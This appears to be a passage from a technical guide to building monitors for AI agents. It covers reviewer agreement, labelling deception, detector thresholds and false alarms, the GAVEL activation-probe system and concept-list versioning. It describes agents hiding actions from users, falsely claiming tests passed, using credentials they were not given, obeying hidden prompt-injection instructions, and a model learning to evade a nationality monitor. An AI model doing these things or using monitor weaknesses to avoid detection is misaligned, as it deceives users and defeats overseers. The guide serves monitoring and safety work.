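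Agreement is also weak evidence that the coders are right. The two ASSESS CT annotators gave the same codes to 67 chunks, but the expert reference gave different codes for about a quarter of them (17). The experts looked for more precise codes even where the annotators agreed, so some of the annotators' codes for those 17 chunks were probably imprecise rather than wrong.

SNOMED CT's formal definitions did not settle the disagreements between coders in two studies, although researchers had hoped they would show that some differing codes meant the same thing. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, applied the definitions to the coding companies' answers, and the results were still not acceptably comparable. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement that logical reasoning could resolve. A different list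 may not help either. Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, compared SNOMED CT with other sets of terms in six languages and found low agreement whichever set the annotators used.

### Differences between countries, reporters and years

Two reviewers in the same office may agree well because they have picked up the same habits. Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*, looked for such habits in reports of lung damage from five drugs in the World Health Organization's global database of side effects. In France and Japan, "Interstitial lung disease" accounted for 55% to 96% of cases. Reports from the United States and Germany more often used "Pneumonitis". A study in 2005 had found a similar division, so two decades of shared terminology had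 not removed it.

The choice of term also depended on who made the report. For the cancer drug nivolumab, "Pneumonitis" made up 63% of the terms in reports from people who were not health professionals, while professionals favoured more specific terms. A newer term, "Immune-mediated lung disease", appeared from 2019 and at times made up as much as 30% of the terms for nivolumab and a similar drug. An analyst who searched only for "Interstitial lung disease" could mistake any of these differences for a difference in the drugs' safety. None of the 22 published analyses that Freppel and colleagues could read discussed how coding had changed over time.

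These reports concern different patients, so some of the variation may be real. Doctors in different countries may also differ in how they diagnose, as well as in how they code. The company can separate real variation from coding differences by mixing the same 20 sessions, unmarked, into every office's queue each quarter. If the offices code those sessions differently, the reviewers must be the cause. For past data, the company can follow Freppel and colleagues' advice and repeat an analysis with alternative codings, or without the offices known to code differently.

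New versions of a list can change the results even when no coder changes their mind. Schroll and colleagues report that when the researchers in the MedDRA study moved from version 5.0 to 6.1, 38 of their 436 terms (9%) changed Preferred Term, System Organ Class or both. That is not far below the 12% of events on which the two coders had differed. Tonéatti, Saïdi and colleagues (2006), who ran the study, considered the effect limited in *Experience using MedDRA for global events coding in HIV clinical trials*. Still, reviewers in an agreement test should use the same version, or the test will count some changes to the list as disagreements.

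### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues sorted the ASSESS CT disagreements by cause. They blamed human error or lack of knowledge 156 times, gaps in the guidelines 38 times, the structure of SNOMED CT 22 times, similar-sounding terms 22 times and the language of the text nine times. Some chunks had more than one cause. The researchers did not interview the annotators, so "human error" probably includes some cases in which the annotator had a reason for their choice. The company can avoid this by asking both reviewers to explain each difference before the third person rules on it.

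| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear record | The log does not show whether the user saw the deletion | Record more, and allow "cannot tell" |
| Overlapping concepts | The agent leaves a failed test out of its report, and two entries seem to fit | Say which entry takes priority, or allow both |
| Missing guideline | No rule says whether deleting a temporary file counts | Add a rule and an example |
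| Poor tool | A search for "password" does not find the entry on credentials | Add synonyms and show related entries |
| Slip or lack of knowledge | The reviewer does not know what a force-push does | Train reviewers and check a sample of their work |
| Real dispute | Reviewers disagree on whether "do whatever it takes" permits using a colleague's key | Have the policy's owner decide, and keep both answers |

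Unclear records need fixing at the source. One ASSESS CT annotator read "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin, but in context it meant three cancer drugs. Tonéatti and colleagues attributed much of their coders' difficulty to the trial doctors' imprecise wording, and concluded that the doctors needed guidelines too. The equivalent fix for a monitor is to change what the agent's software logs.

Overlap between concepts is harder to spot by reading the list. In SNOMED CT, one annotator could code "former smoker" as "Ex-smoker" and another could code it as "Smoker" plus "In the past", with nothing to connect the two. OntoNotes merged overlapping word senses, but people writing a monitor's concept list sometimes have to keep both concepts and write a rule for choosing between them.

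The best evidence for writing more rules comes from Vikström and colleagues, who randomly divided 972 diagnostic categories into three sets. After independently coding each of the first two sets, two coders compared their answers and agreed on new rules. They chose the same concept for 69% of the first set and 83% of the third. Practice may explain part of the rise, and a newcomer might do worse with the rules than the coders who wrote them. The rules did not help with categories whose meaning was obscure. Across the whole study, the coders agreed on only 23% of the categories in the ICD-10 chapter on people's reasons for contacting health services.

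Tools can also raise agreement, as the two browsers in Chiang and colleagues' study suggest. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) found in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* that six medical experts coded more uniformly when a system suggested codes. But a suggestion can lead everyone to the same wrong answer, so the team should check that the experts' answers also match the third person's decisions more often.

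### When models read the rules

Many monitors use a language model to apply written rules, and models disagree with one another as people do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

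Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five, then judged the answers. Each judge received the whole Model Spec and labelled every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for the three together was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher.

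Zhang and colleagues read the disputed answers and found that many resulted from different interpretations of the same wording. The invented company can therefore run a cheap first test of its 40 rules before it asks people to code anything. It can run several models over a few hundred sessions, read the sessions on which they disagree, and reword the rules. Agreement between models is less informative, because they may all misread a rule in the same way.

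Models can also differ in strictness, as the reviewer who flagged 30 sessions did. *SpecEval* (2025) compared three models as judges of how well models followed published specifications. One was consistently lenient and another consistently strict, and two of the three slightly favoured their own answers when applying their own developer's rules. If the company changes the model behind a detector, the detector's alarm rate may therefore change even if the agents behave the same way.

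Examples can lead a model to misapply the rule they are supposed to illustrate. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the people and the model received definitions of several persuasion techniques, along with examples that were slightly broader than the definitions. The people tended to follow the definitions, but the model tended to follow the examples. Such disagreements come from faulty instructions, and the team can remove them by correcting the examples.

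### Why deception is hard to label

Experts may disagree about whether a model "hides an action from the user" even when the wording is clear, because "hides" suggests an intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, which means deliberately trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the model believes and wants, and a transcript may not show either.

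Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception from learned habits that happen to mislead. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may still whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. In one experiment they discuss, developers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the model more likely acquired a reflex than planned this.

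A second difficulty is that researchers often obtain examples of deception by using fictional scenarios that encourage it, and the model may treat such a scenario as an instruction to play a part. Third, a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be lying, or it may have accepted a claim in the new prompt.

More evidence might resolve such cases, but more discussion between reviewers will not. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes. The company could rerun a session and tell the agent that the user has already seen the deletion. If the agent still leaves the deletion out of the report, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

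The company can also avoid the question of intent by renaming the entry "Leaves an action out of its report". The draft rule requires only that the agent "leaves it out of its report", which a reviewer can check, so most of the trouble comes from the entry's current name. With the new name, reviewers would no longer be split between following the name and following the rule, but the entry would also cover innocent omissions. Smith and colleagues consider a similar change, from detecting deception to detecting statements that the model believes to be false, and warn that it still requires knowing what the model believes.

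Agreement on deception in recent studies ranges from excellent to barely better than chance. In *DECOR* (2026), two researchers who specialise in deception labelled 600 scenarios. Their kappa for the models' responses was 0.93 on scenarios about the economy and 0.55 on scenarios about education, although they used the same protocol for both. A single overall figure would have hidden the weaker agreement on education, so the company should report agreement separately for each kind of session as well as for each concept.

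*Lies We Can See* obtained its kappa of 0.79 on logs of a game in which some players are imposters. Annotators looked for 23 small, defined acts instead of judging whether a player was deceptive overall. In *Four Bridges*, three annotators judged games in which one agent knew something the others did not, and alpha rose from 0.71 to 0.76 when they used broader categories. That test covered only 24 games. In both studies, the annotators knew more about the agent's situation than a reviewer of ordinary sessions usually would, which probably helped them agree. The annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence*, recruited online, judged conversations that gave them less information, and their kappas were the lowest.

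### How disagreement limits a detector's score

To measure a detector's accuracy, the team compares its verdicts with reviewers' labels. If the labels contain errors, the detector loses points for being right. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability *r* and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)².

If two reviewers agree on 80% of cases, *r* is about 0.89. A perfect detector scored against one reviewer's labels would therefore appear 89% accurate. Measured differences between detectors are also multiplied by 2*r* − 1, so a real gap of ten percentage points would look like less than eight.

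Camon and colleagues ran their test partly to find the highest performance to expect from software that reads papers. The calculation shows that this maximum can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. A detector that makes fewer errors than the reviewers will agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* reports this pattern for its model and its human annotators.

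The effect is much larger for rare concepts. The two reviewers each flagged 20 sessions, but only 10 of these were the same. If a detector flagged exactly the sessions the second reviewer did and was scored against the first reviewer's labels, it would appear to miss half of all incidents, and half of its alarms would appear false. A manager might reject the detector even though it was as good as one of the company's own experts.

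Adjudication gives a fairer score. Suppose the third person confirms the 10 shared flags and six of the 10 that each reviewer raised alone, which makes 22 incidents. By this count, the same detector found 16 of the 22, or 73%, and 16 of its 20 alarms were correct. We can also roughly estimate how many incidents both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 16 confirmed incidents, or 62.5%. If the second reviewer found the same share of all incidents, there were about 26 in total, and both reviewers missed about four. The true number is probably higher, since an incident that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other. The third person should therefore also read some sessions that neither reviewer flagged.

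### When to keep the disagreement on record

Adjudication gives each session one label, and the rule for choosing that label can greatly change the results. Zhang and colleagues examined the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most. They found that all five models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of these cases if a majority of the judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

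The company should store each reviewer's original answer beside the final label. If reviewers disagreed because of a slip or a missing rule, it can correct the label and use only the final version to train and test detectors. If two informed people still disagree after reading the rule and hearing each other's reasons, forcing a consensus would hide the fact that they apply the concept differently. The team should mark the session as disputed and leave it out of the training data until the policy's owner has decided.

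Test results should include disputed sessions on a separate line. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that its deception monitor scored 0.92 out of 1 against people's majority verdicts, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. That score excludes every response that people labelled unclear. When three other models judged a separate sample of responses under the same instructions, their kappas with the monitor ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, with no true label to show which judgements were right. Excluding unclear cases is reasonable if the report says so, but a monitor in use has to deal with them.

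The company needs a default for live sessions in which an agent may act before reviewers settle their dispute. For example, if an agent is about to delete a database and reviewers have split on similar cases before, the default could be to pause the agent and ask the user. The company can choose that default by comparing the harm of a needless pause with the harm of a wrong deletion, even while reviewers disagree about what to call the act.

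## Turning each concept into a detector and an alarm

To monitor 100,000 sessions a month, the invented company needs clear rules and reviewers who agree on them. For each of its 40 concepts, it also needs a detector that scores every session, a threshold above which the score raises an alarm, and a decision about what the alarm does. If any of these is missing or works badly, the company can't reliably monitor for that concept, even though it is on the list.

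### How GAVEL turns names into alarms

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers every step from a list of names to alarms. Its list has 23 concepts, called "cognitive elements": seven instructions to the user, such as to click a link; three tasks, such as creating content; six behaviours, such as making threats; and seven topics, such as taxation.

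GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short example texts for each concept, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. To find out what the monitored model's activations look like when it deals with a threat, the researchers told it to think about making threats while revising each example, and recorded its activations for every token it wrote in reply. This gave a clearer signal than the weak one they got from only feeding it the examples.

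GAVEL then trains a single classifier on the activations for all 23 concepts. For each short stretch of text, the classifier gives a separate probability for each concept. These need not add up to 1, because a scammer's message can build trust and ask for payment at the same time. If a concept's probability passes its threshold anywhere in the conversation, GAVEL marks the concept as present.

The last step combines the concepts into rules. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or clicking a harmful link, is

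phishing = create content ∧ (click or enter ∨ provide or give ∨ personal information).

The rule is true if the model creates content for the user and at least one of the three concepts in brackets is present. GAVEL can then stop the model, replace its answer or change its activations, although Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. Monitoring added less than 1% to the time the model took to produce each token.

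A team can change a rule without retraining anything, but adding a concept requires new examples and more training. The team can reuse the example texts with another model, but not the activations, and even an update to the same model may make the detector outdated.

Writing a rule in two forms carries a small risk that the two will differ. The paper also prints the phishing rule in a readable syntax, which has "grant" where the formula has "provide or give". These are different concepts on the list, since "grant" covers giving someone access to an account and "provide or give" covers handing over information. The invented company should prevent this by generating the readable version from the rule that runs.

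### What the test results mean

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and GPT-5 checked them. Each kind had 150 misuse conversations, with 50 reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For racism, the harmless ones included questions about the history of ethnic groups.

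GAVEL's average AUC was 0.99. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also trained a classifier on the nine kinds of misuse without using the narrow concepts. The table shows how often each system flagged harmless conversations. The conversations in the last two rows come from public collections unrelated to the nine kinds of misuse.

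| Harmless conversations | GAVEL | Classifier without narrow concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Related to phishing | 0% | 35% |
| Related to any of the nine, on average | Under 1% | 7% |
| UltraChat (conversations with a chatbot) | 8.8% | 3% |
| DialogueSum (everyday dialogues) | 0.8% | 0% |

The narrow concepts clearly helped with harmless conversations that resembled misuse. But on UltraChat, GAVEL raised nearly three times as many false alarms as the simpler classifier. A general chatbot's traffic probably looks more like UltraChat than the specially written sets.

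The form of the rules may be part of the reason. Suppose each of the four detectors in the phishing rule goes off by mistake in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. At least one of the three in brackets will go off in 14% of these conversations, but "create content" will go off together with at least one of them in only 0.7%. If a user asks for a harmless essay or email, though, the model really is creating content, so "create content" goes off correctly and the rule is triggered by mistake in 14% of such conversations.

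Some rules are also broader than the harm they are meant to detect. The rule for election propaganda is "create content ∧ electoral politics", which a student's essay on the history of voting would satisfy. The alarm would be false even though both detectors were correct, so retraining them would not help.

Rozenfeld and colleagues designed the concepts, the rules and the main test sets. The AUC of 0.99 therefore shows that the method works on the misuse they had in mind, as described by the same language model that wrote the training examples. They also tried three outside benchmarks, with new concepts and rules that software wrote from a description of each benchmark. GAVEL caught 76% of the phishing cases, 97% of the political ones, 91% of the racist ones and 98% of the homophobic ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these tests, so the results don't show whether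 GAVEL also flagged a lot of harmless text.

The best argument for reading activations comes from GAVEL's tests with disguised misuse. On plain conversations, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did about as well by reading the text as GAVEL did by reading activations. When an attacker buried the harmful content in harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 15% of the election propaganda, while GAVEL caught 99%. But when the attacker told the monitored model to avoid detection, GAVEL caught 71% of the tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%.

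### Checking that a detector has learned its own concept

Text that breaks a rule usually looks suspicious in other ways too, so a detector can do well in tests by recognising suspicious text in general. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested activation probes and guard models, which are classifiers that check text against a policy, on cases designed to rule out this shortcut. All the low-compute detectors performed at or barely above chance when judging a case against a specific rule. The researchers redesigned one to make it take the rule into account, but deleting the rule still made no difference to its accuracy.

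The failure was specific to detectors that classify a case in a single pass. A language model that works through the rule and the case step by step may avoid it, which is another reason to use one where a concept depends on what the user permitted.

The company can check for the same shortcut by running each detector on known cases of the other 39 concepts. If the detector for "Uses a credential it was not given" also goes off on most false claims about tests, it is picking up misconduct in general. Its alarms may still be worth reading, but the monthly count of credential cases would be meaningless, and a reviewer would start each case with the wrong explanation.

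### Why a good ranking can give useless alarms

AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an alarm depends on a threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless sessions and 10 harmful ones, and each harmful session ranks above 92 of the harmless sessions and below the other eight. The AUC is 0.92, which is high. If the team can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless sessions, no more than five of the 100 can score above the threshold. All 10 harmful sessions then fall below it and raise no alarm.

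Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found almost exactly this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor read the agent's activations just after it received these instructions and predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent did not always behave the same way. The table compares the result with two other tests, in which the monitor combined activations with the text.

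| What the monitor had to predict | AUC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether the agent will obey hidden instructions | 0.922 | 0% (0 of 38) | 11% (4 of 38) |

The three AUCs are close together, but the shares caught at the 5% setting range from 0% to 72%. The AgentDojo result has two caveats. The AUC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Gao had also planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and labels the test as too small. Still, a monitor able to catch 10% of such cases would have had less than a 2% chance of missing all 38. The main monitor Gao had chosen in advance, which read only the last token, caught two of the 38.

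In Gao's other two tests, activations helped a monitor catch more than it could from the text alone, so Gao does not conclude that activation monitors are useless. The study used one small agent model and one type of attack for AgentDojo, so it can't show how often such failures happen. It does show that a team can't infer the number of useful alarms from an AUC. *AASE* (2026), which describes another set of activation probes, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three company policies, but a buyer would still need to know what share of cases the probes catch at a false-alarm rate the company can accept.

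The detector with the higher AUC can be the worse choice. In an exploratory analysis, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting did much worse than the original, so the method does not reliably improve detection.

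### How many harmless sessions a threshold needs

To set a threshold, the company runs the detector on sessions it knows to be harmless. The most cautious choice is to raise an alarm only when a session scores higher than every session in that sample. This threshold would flag more than 5% of future harmless sessions only if all *m* sessions in the sample happened to come from the lowest-scoring 95%. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% when *m* is 59. So with 59 independent harmless sessions, the team can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general, for a limit *α*,

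*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *α*).

To be confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, the team needs 299 harmless sessions, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. This calculation covers only false alarms, and a threshold high enough to exclude all of these sessions may also miss every harmful one. With a larger sample, the team can let a few harmless sessions exceed the threshold and still be confident of the limit.

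The sessions used to set a threshold must be independent, but agent tests often contain many versions of the same task. In a test with a browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao counts this as declining to set a threshold, because a false-alarm rate of zero is meaningless if the monitor can't raise an alarm.

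The invented company has plenty of sessions, but it doesn't know which are harmless. In a random sample of 3,000, about three will contain a listed behaviour. If the team treats all 3,000 as harmless, one of those three may get the highest score and set the threshold too high for the detector to catch that behaviour. For each detector, a reviewer can avoid reading every session by starting with the highest-scoring one and working down to the first harmless one, whose score becomes the threshold.

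A threshold set on one group of sessions can produce a different false-alarm rate on another. On AgentDojo, Gao set a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, but the main monitor flagged 18.7% of them in the test. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate that high would have occurred by chance about once in 570 tries. The rate can also be lower in ordinary use. At one fixed threshold, the cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in its main test set, which was deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The company should set thresholds on its own traffic and check them again when the work changes.

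An average false-alarm rate can also hide the fact that one group of users gets most of the false alarms. In Gao's test, a monitor based on the visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases at the 5% setting. All of those false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of three error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Attacks are rare and ordinary prompts are extremely common, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts affects far more people than an equal rise in the rate of missed attacks.

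The results reflect these weights. The probe selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless single questions and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about security. It missed 8.6% of simple attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. A company that employs many security engineers would probably want different weights.

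The invented company's weights should depend on what the alarm does. If an alarm stops an agent in the middle of its work, a false one annoys a user immediately. If it adds the session to a reviewer's queue, a false one costs a few minutes of reading. One concept can therefore have two thresholds, a high one for stopping the session and a lower one for review. For the three example concepts, the team might choose:

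| Concept | What the detector does | When it runs | What an alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a credential it was not given | A program spots the credential, and a language model looks for permission | Before the command runs | Pauses the agent and asks the user |
| Claims a test passed that it did not run | A language model finds the claim, and a program looks for the test run | Before the user sees the report | Tells the agent to run the test |
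| Hides an action from the user | A language model compares the commands with the final report | After the session | Sends the session to a reviewer |

### False alarms from repeated checks and many concepts

A detector may check a session many times, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If every check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

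1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate per check has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten checks. A 0.1% rate per command gives an 18% chance over a session of 200 commands. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by the share of whole conversations flagged, since a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. They found that the longest coding sessions were more likely to set off a false alarm.

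The same formula applies to a list of concepts. Suppose the invented company gets each of its 40 detectors down to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session. If their errors are independent, the monitor flags 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, of harmless sessions. That is about 3,900 false alarms a month, compared with 100 sessions that contain a listed behaviour. Even if the detectors catch all 100, only one alarm in 40 is real.

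Detectors often make mistakes on the same sessions, which lowers the total number of false alarms. The total would be about 100 a month if all 40 detectors flagged exactly the same harmless sessions, and about 4,000 if no two ever flagged the same one. The team can estimate the overlap by running all 40 on the same few thousand harmless sessions and counting how many sessions at least one detector flags. A low count can also mean that the detectors have all learned to spot trouble in general rather than their individual concepts.

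Making half of all alarms real by adjusting thresholds alone would be very hard. If the detectors' errors were independent, each detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0025%, or one harmless session in 40,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, the team would need about 120,000 harmless sessions, which is more than a month of its traffic. With thresholds that high, the detectors would probably also miss many real cases.

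A second check on the flagged sessions is more practical. The system built by Kramár and colleagues allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

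Suppose the invented company has a language model reread all 4,000 flagged sessions, and the model keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 290 sessions a month, nearly a third of them real. This works only if the language model makes different mistakes from the detectors. If both treat "clean up my branches" as permission to delete everything, the second check will miss the case too.

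Each concept with its own alarm adds false alarms, even if the behaviour never occurs. The company can keep a rare, minor concept on the list for reviewers to use in coding but give it no alarm. Because this avoids some false alarms, the company can accept more of them from the most dangerous concepts and lower the thresholds for those.

### What coverage meant for security products

Computer security already has a much larger list of this kind. The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Version 11 had 191 techniques, such as deleting logs to hide an intrusion, grouped under 14 broader goals. Companies buy endpoint detection products to watch their computers for signs of attack, and vendors advertise how many ATT&CK techniques their products cover.

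*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines the rules of three leading products as they stood in October 2022. A product covers a technique, in the usual sense, if at least one of its rules is labelled with that technique.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
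| Techniques with at least one high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

The last row leaves out rules that the vendors rate as low or medium risk. Security staff are less likely to look at alarms from these rules, so about half of the coverage may be of little practical use. Even a high-risk rule may detect only one of many ways to carry out a technique. For example, one Carbon Black rule labelled as covering the removal of evidence detects only the clearing of logs by a particular Windows program.

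No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues read the techniques' descriptions to find out why. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers that the products watch, and eight take place elsewhere, such as on social media. A vendor could raise its coverage by writing poor rules for some of these techniques, but its customers would get more false alarms.

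Products also used different labels for the same threat. At least two products had rules for 37 threats. For 19 of these, no two products shared a label, and only one threat had identical labels across products. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because one piece of malware can do many things. But Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows network tool, and Elastic's label suggests that the attacker is controlling the computer, while Splunk's suggests that the attacker is stealing data. An investigator could reach a different conclusion about the same event depending on which product the company had bought.

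A firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE warns against treating the catalogue as a checklist. The coverage percentages don't show how many attacks each product would catch, and neither do the figures from Virkud and colleagues, who studied the rules but did not run attacks against the products.

The invented company could make the same mistake by telling its managers that the monitor covers 40 concepts out of 40. It should report test results for each concept instead, including those that have none:

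| Concept | Detector | Real cases caught in testing | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a test passed that it did not run | Yes | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3,000 |
| Uses a credential it was not given | Yes | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3,000 |
| Hides an action from the user | Yes | No cases yet | 9 of 3,000 |
| Sends company data to an outside service | No, the logs omit network traffic | None | None |

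Counts are better than percentages here because readers can see from "3 of 4" how small the sample is. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The last row is the most useful for a manager. No detector can find behaviour that isn't logged, so the company has to either record network traffic or block the agents' access to outside services.

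## Changing the list or the model without losing track

Suppose the invented company's monitor finds 20 sessions in April in which an agent misled its user, and 36 in May. Between the two months, the safety team replaced one of its concepts with a broader one, and the company moved its agents to a new model. The team can't tell from the two totals whether the agents became less honest or the broader concept is catching conduct that the old one missed.

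The list has gaps and some unclear rules, so the team can't avoid the problem by freezing it. But the team can make each change in a way that lets people compare the months before and after.

### Five reasons for a change

Maintainers usually record what they changed in a new version, but often not why. Ceusters and Smith (2006) complained in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies* that new releases came with very little information about the reasons for changes. One system they discuss could record 27 kinds of edit, such as merging two concepts, but not the reason for an edit.

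They distinguished four reasons for a change: the world changed, scientists' knowledge of it changed, the list's editors reconsidered what is relevant to its purpose, or the editors corrected a mistake, such as a duplicate entry under a different spelling. The owner of an AI monitor has a fifth reason, a change in the watched model. A new model is strictly a change in the world, but it needs its own line in the log because it can break the detectors while every concept and rule remains valid.

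| Reason | Example | What to do with old sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Agents can now make payments, so the team adds "Makes a payment without approval" | Nothing, since no earlier session can match |
| Knowledge changed | A reviewer discovers that agents have been switching off security scanners for months | Search the logs and code the cases |
| The purpose changed | Managers want the monitor to report wasted computing time too | Code them only if someone needs the history |
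| An error was corrected | Two entries describe the same conduct | Keep one entry and link the other's cases to it |
| The watched model changed | The agents move to a new version | Keep the codes and retest the detectors |

Knowing why a concept was added helps an analyst interpret a count of zero from before it was added. If agents could not make payments before May, April's count of unapproved payments really was zero. But if reviewers only noticed the scanner problem in May, April's count is zero because nobody had looked for it.

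*Predicting the Extension of Biomedical Ontologies* reports that biomedical ontologies change mainly because of new knowledge and corrected errors. A monitor's owner should expect many more changes that come from the agent's tools and the model behind it, because these change much faster than human anatomy. Even large projects record the reasons for changes imperfectly. SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for clinical records, includes a change history, but *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* found that it only partly separates changes in the world from changes in knowledge.

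A list can also get worse when nobody edits it. Ceusters and Smith point out that a term becomes an error if the thing it refers to ceases to exist and the list's authors don't notice. For example, if the company stopped using a deployment tool but kept the entry "Bypasses the deployment tool's approval step", every later alarm for that entry would be false.

Ceusters and Smith also proposed a way to score the improvement from one version to the next by counting the errors in each entry. Suppose a list's maintainers repair a badly encoded term in version 2 and count that as one error removed. In version 3 they delete the term because they have realised that the thing it named never existed. They must then rescore the earlier versions, giving the term four errors in version 1 and three errors in version 2. The score therefore measures how much the maintainers currently believe they have improved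 the list, and later discoveries can change it. A team of five probably doesn't need to calculate these scores, but any team can record why each entry changed, which the scoring depends on.

### Rules for keeping old records readable

In 1998 the medical informatics researcher James Cimino published *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, a set of requirements that many vocabularies still follow. He collected them from a decade of research on why hospitals' software could not share data. *Medical Vocabularies*, a SNOMED International training guide based on the January 2026 editorial rules, explains how SNOMED CT meets each requirement.

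The most important rule for a monitor is that an existing concept's meaning never changes. The concept's name may change if the meaning stays the same. In Cimino's example, maintainers could safely rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they added a separate concept for pacemakers that work through the skin. They could not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because doctors used the older term for hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, so a patient who received that diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C.

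The invented company faces this question when it wants to rename the concept "Hides an action from the user" to "Leaves an action out of its report". The written rule would stay the same, but some reviewers had followed the old name and flagged only omissions that seemed deliberate. If the team kept the concept and changed only its name, readers would take those reviewers' old codes as judgments about a broader concept than the one they had applied. The team should create a new concept and stop using the old one.

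Under Cimino's rules, maintainers mark an outdated concept as inactive instead of deleting it, so that coders can't choose it for new cases but people can still look up what it meant. *OnEX*, a study of changes in life science ontologies, found that curators deleted or retired about 25 concepts a month in the Gene Ontology and about 50 a month in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, although both more than doubled in size over five years. Annotations that refer to these concepts may need to be deleted or adapted. If a concept has been deleted, whoever adapts its annotations has to guess what the original coder meant.

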